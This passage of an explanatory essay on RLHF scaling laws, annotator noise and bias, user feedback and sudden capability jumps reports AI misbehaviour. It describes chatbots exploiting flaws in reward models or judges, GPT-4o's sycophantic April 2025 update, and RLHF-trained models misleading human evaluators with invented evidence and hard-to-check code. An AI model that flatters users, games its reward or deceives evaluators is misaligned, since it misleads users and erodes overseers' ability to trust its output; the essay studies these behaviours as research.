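where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting version, and R is zero at the start. The number α measures how fast true quality rises at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The gain from α grows in proportion to d, while the loss from β grows with d squared, so the loss always wins in the end.

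The reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gain is gone. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which requires choosing among about 150 answers. At a KL divergence of 16, the answers are no better than they were at the start.

If more comparisons halved β in this example, the peak reward would double to 2. But the peak would also move to a KL divergence of 16, and best-of-n selection would need about 24 million answers per prompt to reach it. Better feedback makes harder optimization worthwhile, but a developer has to do that optimization to get the full benefit.

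Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also fitted the results when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula with log d in place of the d inside the brackets, which makes the decline slower.

More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less overoptimization, but no clean formula described how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Training once on four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once changed nothing, so computing power used this way was no substitute for new judgements.

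### Comparisons as a search for the best answer

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing link between the number of comparisons and the achievable gain. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting version that the developer allows. They proved that, in a simplified model of RLHF, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

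$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of log M and K limits the improvement, so more comparisons don't help a developer who barely optimizes, and optimizing harder doesn't help one who has few comparisons.

The simplified model has a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn at random from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A system that knows nothing about the rewards can only pick a suitable answer at random, which earns μ on average. The benefit of comparisons is how far they raise the average reward above μ.

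M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The system has no information about the other answers in the pool, so choosing one of them gives an average reward of only μ. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. Even if the system learned their exact rewards, it could do no better than choose the best of about 2pM random draws.

The best draw from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Higher values are rarer, so each further gain takes many more draws.

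The exact bound has a short proof. Let Z be the amount by which the best of N draws exceeds the mean. For any positive number t, the quantity e^{tZ} is at most the sum of the corresponding quantities for all N draws, and for a bell curve each of those averages e^{t²σ²/2}. So the average of e^{tZ} is at most N times e^{t²σ²/2}. Jensen's inequality says that the average of tZ is at most the logarithm of the average of e^{tZ}, which gives

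$$E[Z] \le \frac{\log N}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). The number of comparisons enters the law through N, so it appears inside a logarithm and a square root.

The KL budget limits the gain in a similar way. As in best-of-n selection, keeping the best of N suitable answers uses up at most log N of KL divergence. A budget of K therefore pays for a search through about e^K answers, and the best of e^K draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues proved that no other way of spending the budget can beat this limit. Together the two limits give

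$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where the extra 1 is a technicality.

Developers can get close to this bound. With M comparisons, they can compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers (774 answers for M = 300,000) and so rank the whole set. Picking the highest-ranked suitable answer then gives the best of about p√(2M) draws. This is far fewer than 2pM, but log √M is half of log M, so for large budgets the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. If people's choices are noisy, developers can rank answers by the share of comparisons they won, and the errors in picking the best answer shrink as the set grows.

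The result also implies that the optimization budget K should grow in step with log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

The rewards of real answers don't follow a neat bell curve, so Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had a small Qwen model write 600 answers to each. They split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, stood in for human judges and picked the better answer in each pair.

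They then trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each model by having it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The 70B model scored the choices to give their true reward, and they recorded the highest true reward reached at any number of answers. This maximum is the height of the peak in Gao and colleagues' formula.

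For each setting, they fitted several curves of the form a + b·f(M), with constant a and slope b, to ten such peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that a curve explains, for the smallest reward model and best-of-n selection.

| Assumed growth, f(M) | R² with noiseless choices | R² with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
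| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but it is much less decisive between √(log M) and log M. With noiseless choices, √(log M) fitted better for every reward model, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two larger ones. With noisy choices, where chance had reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model. The fits were also looser, with R² for √(log M) between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy choices need more comparisons before the predicted pattern appears.

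The choice between the two curves matters little in practice, because both are nearly flat at large M. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.55, an increase of about 25%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, raises it by about 17%. These percentages apply only to the √(log M) term. The fitted curves also include the constant a, so the gain in reward can rise by a larger or smaller percentage. One extra comparison at 300,000 adds less than a hundredth of what it adds at 3,000.

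The experiment has two major limitations. First, the preferences came from the 70B model rather than from people, and they may be more consistent and easier to learn than those of a crowd of annotators. Second, the experiment did not retrain a chatbot. The reward models selected among answers that another model had already written. A second version of the test gave higher-scoring answers more weight, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. Real training can fall short of that ideal, and it can also produce answers that the starting model would almost never write.

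The bell-curve assumption seems to matter less. The true rewards in the experiment were skewed, with more very bad answers than a bell curve would have, and the predicted pattern appeared anyway. The experiment's design probably made the returns look better than they often are, because Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets also covered more subjects.

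### What happens when developers retrain the chatbot

Hou and colleagues did retrain chatbots, with 9 to 200 billion parameters, and found even flatter returns. In one experiment with more than 200,000 prompts, the chatbot's score from the reward model rose throughout training, but its results on mathematics and programming benchmarks improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Larger chatbots also gained less. With the same 32B reward model, the average improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9B chatbot to 1.9% for a 200B one.

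That experiment added only prompts, and the reward model supplied all the judgements. It shows that more training against a fixed reward model soon stops helping, but it didn't test the effect of new judgements. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models keep RLHF from scaling. If so, better feedback would be more valuable.

Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model's training data, using up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. The returns were better here, and the reward model improved at choosing among answers almost in proportion to the number of questions. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than having fewer questions with more solutions. But these improvements carried over only partly to the chatbots they trained with the reward model.

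ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a similar result on a larger scale. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding 5 million new prompts to the existing 1 million did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the judging model rated the chatbot's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had won by exploiting flaws in the judging model.

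They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the chatbot had more to learn and less opportunity to exploit the judge. This selection, combined with a schedule that put programming and mathematics first, raised the overall score of their larger model from 49.7 to 50.8 on one test set and from 34.0 to 35.4 on a harder one. Performance fell when they used 20% or 50% of the new prompts. This experiment also added prompts rather than comparisons, so it is better evidence about the limits of an existing judge than about the value of new human judgement.

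Both teams gained little from more prompts, but how a developer gathers comparisons can greatly change the returns. Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the rewards. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind picked pairs during training, updating both the reward model and a 9B chatbot after every 64 comparisons. The reward model also estimated its uncertainty about each answer, and the algorithm used those estimates to decide which answers to compare next.

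With fewer than 20,000 choices, their chatbot did as well as one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000 choices between answers from the starting version. They expect the advantage to grow, so that a million choices would match a billion gathered the ordinary way, but that projection goes far beyond their data, which stopped at 200,000 choices. They too used a model in place of people, a large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same model judged the finished chatbots. Even the measured tenfold saving would be large. Under the square-root-log law, a tenfold increase from 20,000 comparisons raises the term by only about 11%, so making each comparison ten times as informative would mainly save money rather than improve quality.

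### What shrinking returns mean for the bottleneck claim

The returns to computing power also shrink, so shrinking returns alone don't refute the bottleneck claim. The relevant difference is how fast they shrink. In pretraining, a model's prediction error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in data or model size cuts it by roughly the same percentage. The square-root-log term grows by a smaller percentage with each successive tenfold increase.

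Even when feedback is the limiting input, more of it can add little. If a laboratory's KL budget already exceeds log M, further optimization brings no gain, and only more comparisons would help. The plateaus that Hou and colleagues and the ByteDance team found could be cases of this. But even ten times Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would raise the square-root-log term by only about 8%.

A chatbot can still improve after RLHF has reached the limit of what it can add. In Aouad and colleagues' model, comparisons help a system find the best of the answers it could already give. Better pretraining can raise the average quality of those answers, μ, without more comparisons. This fits OpenAI's view that RLHF mostly unlocks abilities a model already has.

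These results count most against the quantity version of the bottleneck claim, because they suggest that once a developer has a few hundred thousand ordinary comparisons, more of the same kind should improve its chatbot only slowly. The coverage version is much less affected. The first comparisons help the most, so a few thousand could still make a large difference on a subject where the developer has none, such as Polish tax law.

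## What limits the quality of feedback

Better comparisons could add a lot even when more of the same kind would add little, depending on what is wrong with the ones a developer already has. Random errors, such as misreading a sentence, cancel out as labels accumulate. But if most annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, collecting more labels only measures that bias more precisely.

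### The cost of random error

The rate at which annotators agree gives an estimate of their random error. Suppose that one answer in every comparison really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is q² + (1 − q)². This rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2q-1)^2$$

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so on these assumptions each picked the better answer about 84% of the time.

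Errors weaken every pattern in the labels by a factor of 2q − 1, which is 0.68 here. If perfect judges favoured answers with a worked example by 10 percentage points, these contractors would favour them by only 6.8. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin 0.68 times as large takes 1/0.68² times as many labels, or about 2.2. Each label therefore carries roughly 2a − 1, or 46%, of the information of a perfect one. (The approximation works best when the margins are small.)

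Other studies report similar agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method of producing preference data with AI, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% that the paper uses for comparison. People are not very consistent with their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered details about them, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

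| Who agreed | Agreement | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contractors, with each other | 73% | 2.2 |
| Annotators for *TaP*, with each other | Nearly 80% | 1.7 |
| Comparison range given in *TaP* | 60–75% | 5 to 2 |
| Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with their own earlier choice | 68% | 2.8 |

Participants in the memory study repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. By the same formula, a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one. The sample was tiny, however, and a "no difference" option makes the formula less exact. This matters more as chatbots improve, because more of the comparisons are close, as happened with Llama 2.

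A developer can reduce errors by asking three people about each comparison and taking the majority view. If each person is right 84% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. But this is usually a poor use of money, because three labels on three different comparisons carry nearly twice as much information as three on the same one and cover more subjects.

Random error is a fairly small obstacle. Replacing Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons with 2.2 times fewer perfect ones would lower the square-root-log term by only about 3%. Noise makes feedback more expensive, but a developer with enough money can compensate by buying more labels.

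### When disagreement isn't error

The calculation assumes that every comparison has a right answer, but many don't. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements between annotators and traced many of them to different tastes in length, format and style, or to different views on when a chatbot should refuse a request. If readers are evenly split on whether they like bullet points, more labels will measure the split more precisely, but a single reward for each answer still can't reflect both preferences.

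Some annotators may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. Annotators can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, so asking the same annotator again would not reveal the problem.

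Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators merely add noise. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors scattered evenly around the truth would mostly have cancelled out, so removing those annotators should have changed the averages little. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their result applies mainly to judgements about values, where the bottleneck claim depends most on reliable human feedback.

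### Biases that more labels cannot remove

Suppose that the shorter of two answers is better, but each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one because it looks more thorough. The majority of 101 annotators would then be wrong about 98% of the time. Agreement rates don't reveal this kind of bias and can rise with it. If 90% of annotators chose the longer answer, any two of them would agree 82% of the time.

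*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Reward models learn these biases along with useful preferences, and training then pushes the chatbot to satisfy both.

Recent measurements suggest that length still biases reward models, though not always in favor of longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. It paired an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one that was either its normal length, about 170 words, or padded to nearly 480. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was its normal length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored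 a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by finding the corresponding pattern in a reward model's internal activity and subtracting it. This did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. These tests measured reward models rather than people, so some of the bias may come from how developers built the models.

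Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a chatbot trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery came to exploit the other bias more too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the concern that a model trained not to give in to users may also fail to change its answer when they are right.

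Chatbots have become less agreeable by some measures. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that three models from 2024 agreed with users' stated views much less often than earlier OpenAI models did. The 2024 models gave neutral answers more often, but their agreement on subjects such as atheism and abortion still varied with the language of the conversation. These models were about two years old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

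### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to user feedback. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said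 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI had given the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This test relied on the same kind of reaction as the new reward, so it had the same bias, and testing ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and released the update because users had responded well.

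OpenAI published no measurements of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the problem. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The episode is still good evidence that a very large amount of feedback can make a chatbot worse, and that a company with many users may not notice the decline from their reactions.

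### Answers that people cannot check

A bias is easier to correct when someone can recognize the better answer, but people often can't do this on hard questions. Wen and colleagues tested the effects of RLHF in these conditions.

In one task, a chatbot answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, who had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged answers from before and after RLHF. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness.

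| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

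The trained chatbot's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. Faulty programs often passed those tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. When the researchers trained a chatbot on actual correctness instead, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

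In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect came from faults in the experiment. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not reward correct answers over plausible but wrong ones. The chatbot received passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators.

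In a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say they left the passage out deliberately, to imitate people who have too little time to check long documents. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software.

The original study probably overstates the effects that a well-run laboratory would see, because the study's chatbot could not read the question properly. But the critique supports the idea that what the judge can check limits the quality of feedback. When Chandna and colleagues reran their improved setup with the passages cut as before, accuracy rose little above chance, so a lack of information was enough to stop RLHF from improving accuracy. It was not enough to make RLHF produce deception, since the chatbot did not become more misleading in that run.

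### Whether human judgement sets an error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, offers a mathematical version of this limit. The main theorem is that a system trained only on human judgements keeps making errors above the best achievable rate, however much data and computing power it gets. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Everything that training reveals about the right answers comes through human judgements.
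2. Training finds the model that best fits those judgements.
3. The model that best fits people's judgements has a true error rate at least γ above the best possible, where γ is greater than zero.

Under these assumptions, the trained model's error stays at least γ above the best possible. This follows almost immediately, because the second assumption specifies which model training will find, and the third is that this model does worse than the best possible one. The theorem doesn't show that human judgement has such a gap.

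Random error alone doesn't create one, although Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise among the sources of the floor. Suppose that a model's task is to pick the better of two answers, and that annotators make mistakes at random at a rate e below one half. The model disagrees with an annotator when exactly one of them is wrong. If its true error rate is R, its rate of disagreement with the labels is

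$$R(1-e) + (1-R)e = e + (1-2e)R$$

This is lowest when R is lowest, so the model that disagrees least with people is also the most accurate. At an error rate of 16%, a perfect model would disagree with 16% of the labels, and every other model would disagree with more. Only errors that favour particular kinds of answer can cause training to select a worse model.

Even a bias that varies from one way of answering to another need not cause a shortfall, contrary to the RLHF version of the theorem. If the bias made differences in quality between answers look twice as large, the best answers would still score highest.

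The argument is more convincing for answers that people cannot tell apart. If judges react in exactly the same way to valid proofs and to proofs with a subtle flaw, their judgements contain no information about which proofs are valid. If 30% of the proofs are flawed, a system with no other source of information will misclassify at least 30% of them, however many judgements it collects.

The paper's experiments add little support. On real preference data, the reward models trained on human labels picked the preferred answer only 40% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were still improving as the data grew from 2,000 to 16,000 comparisons, so they had not reached a floor. In a test on school mathematics, accuracy was 69.6% with the human-based signal and 100% when an added signal replaced it completely, but the added signal was the answer key, which guaranteed a perfect score.

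An error floor limits the quality a model can reach rather than acting as a bottleneck, and it holds only for questions where people cannot recognize the right answer and developers have no other way to check it. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that running code or looking up sources can lower the floor or remove it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes errors that extra context can resolve from a subjective part that context leaves unchanged. For instance, more information can help a judge spot a false citation, but it won't settle which of two poems is better.

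### How much help judges can get

The usual reply to these arguments is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so people can train a chatbot to write better answers than their own. This advantage is smaller for long or technical work. A reviewer checking that a legal memo has missed no relevant case may have to repeat the search. Similarly, checking an answer in Wen and colleagues' reading task meant reading most of the passage.

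Judges can also use tools, as the programming students did when they ran tests, but the students still misjudged 31% of programs even before RLHF. Their tests were short and simple, and helped only when they happened to trigger the fault. This made them a poor substitute for the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

AI can help judges by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing more tests, criticizing an answer or debating another model in front of them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, where judges need the most help. Automatic checks can have persistent blind spots as well. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) presents a simple model in which repeated correction removes the errors a checker can detect, but reduces other errors only if the corrections happen to carry over to them. If a checker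 could detect 15 of every 20 errors and nothing carried over, the other five would remain after any number of rounds.

Raters with more time, expertise and relevant documents would probably improve feedback on difficult questions more than additional quick judgements would. This supports the claim that the quality of feedback is the bottleneck, and it fits laboratories' growing spending on specialists.

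### Why users' feedback is thin and vague

Users could supply much of this knowledge for free, since a tax lawyer who asks a chatbot about tax law can often see what is wrong with the answer. But users explain little. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992 (about 4%) contained feedback. Many comments were as brief as "wrong". The measured share depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues found feedback in most of the second messages they labelled, but they counted rephrased requests and looked only at users who had continued the conversation.

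To find out why users explain so little, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. They identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability:** the chatbot makes claims that are hard to check, so the user skims them or accepts them unchecked.
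- **Communication:** the user can tell that something is wrong but struggles to explain it, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user responds with a bare "try again".

Effort is a factor in all four. One participant admitted that "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it", and another would leave a task if the chatbot had not succeeded within 15 to 20 minutes. This is reasonable for someone who wants a finished document. A detailed explanation may help the developer and future users, but the person writing it does all the work. Inexperienced users often didn't know that they could give feedback.

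The interface also affects the quality of feedback. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the product's feedback buttons. They concluded that the design encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. If the people who press the buttons are similarly unrepresentative, even a large number of ratings will reflect their tastes.

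Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface that lets users highlight and comment on parts of an answer, compare versions side by side, and open a panel of model-generated questions about what they want changed. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers scored every message in which a participant assessed or corrected an answer.

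| Measure of feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Specified what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clear and unambiguous | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. Better tools made it easier to point at a problem, but not necessarily to describe it. Even with these tools, nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback remained on them, and average ratings of productivity and of the finished text hardly changed.

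The trial was small, and its participants had volunteered to spend an hour on the tasks. People in a hurry might ignore the extra features. The researchers also did not train a model on the comments, so it is unknown how much more a chatbot would learn from the longer ones. Still, the results suggest that product design causes part of the shortage of good feedback, and that a developer could ease the shortage without hiring more annotators.

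## What would count as a sudden jump

The jump claim is that capability will rise suddenly once feedback passes some level, or once a system's own use supplies the feedback. Testing this claim requires a definition of "suddenly," which people use to mean three different things.

A threshold is a level of an input at which the effect of adding more changes sharply. A discontinuity is a step in a measured trend that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, as when a quantity that doubled every two years starts to double every year.

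A threshold, a discontinuity and an acceleration can each happen without the other two. A threshold causes no change over time if every developer is already past it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an example of a discontinuity on its own, the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, seems to have built it because he thought it was a good idea, and on many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Book production in Western Europe is closer to pure acceleration. It doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterwards, and this faster growth is clearer than any single step.

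Progress can also be fast without a discontinuity. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose face rises continuously but is still too steep to ski down. The post discusses Tom Davidson's model, which predicts that AI will take about three years to progress continuously from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them.

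### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large. It calls a jump robust if the new point clearly breaks from the earlier trend.

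The group examined 38 technological trends and found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from such jumps. The group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

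Two of the trends were in AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. Chess program ratings rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in image recognition, though the comparison rests on just two years of earlier results.

Ten years of progress in one step is a very demanding standard in a fast-moving field. A metric that doubles every year would have to rise about a thousandfold at once to meet it. An eightfold rise, equal to three years of progress, would fall short even though it would greatly surprise the industry.

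The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years on a curve that fits their acceleration. An observer who ignores acceleration in AI progress could likewise mistake it for a jump.

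Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in the other metrics, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. Such jumps can be narrow. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A jump on one chatbot benchmark may be equally narrow.

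### How gradual progress can cause a jump

The history of flight is the best precedent for the jump claim. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. When an aeroplane first crossed non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

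Intercontinental missiles had a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft in 1957. Grace points out that someone who compared the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

A chatbot could follow the same pattern if its knowledge and style kept improving while some other weakness, such as unreliability, kept people from using it for serious work. Fixing that weakness would then make all the earlier progress useful at once. If feedback fixed it, the jump claim would be right about the timing, though most of the improvement would have come from other sources.

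Discontinuities and acceleration are different, but they often occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, a real jump in conversational ability would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

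### Capability, usefulness and adoption

Capability is what a system can do in a test, usefulness is how much it helps people do what they want, and adoption is how many people use it. A jump in one can happen without a jump in the others. The steamship Great Eastern was a jump in capability but not in usefulness, since its owners never filled its cargo holds and it lost money for years. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it is unclear whether they were cheaper for the same explosive power.

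A small gain in capability can also bring a large gain in usefulness. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns and one bad answer ruins it. If each answer is good with probability p, independently of the others, the whole conversation succeeds with probability p²⁰. The success rate is 12% when p is 90%, 36% when p is 95%, and 82% when p is 99%. Raising p from 90% to 99% would add only 9 percentage points to the score on a test of single answers, but users would notice that most of their conversations had started to succeed.

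Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the measure. Suppose the error rate per turn halves every year, from 40% to 20% to 10%. If errors are independent, the chance of completing 20 turns without one rises from almost zero to 1.2% to 12%. On a straight-line trend through the first two success rates, the last increase would have taken 9.6 years. It took one, so the success rate jumped 8.6 years ahead of its trend while the error rate kept halving at the same pace.

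The rise is also less abrupt than it looks. For success to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate has to fall from about 11% to about 0.5%, which takes four to five halvings. Longer conversations need a lower error rate before they start to succeed, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes four to five halvings. At one halving a year, the rise would take over four years, and it would be sudden only if the error rate fell suddenly.

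Mistakes do less harm in real conversations than in this example, because users notice some of them and get the chatbot to fix them. If users got half of the bad answers fixed, 90% reliability would work as well as 95% does without fixes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of problems that included adding three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters.

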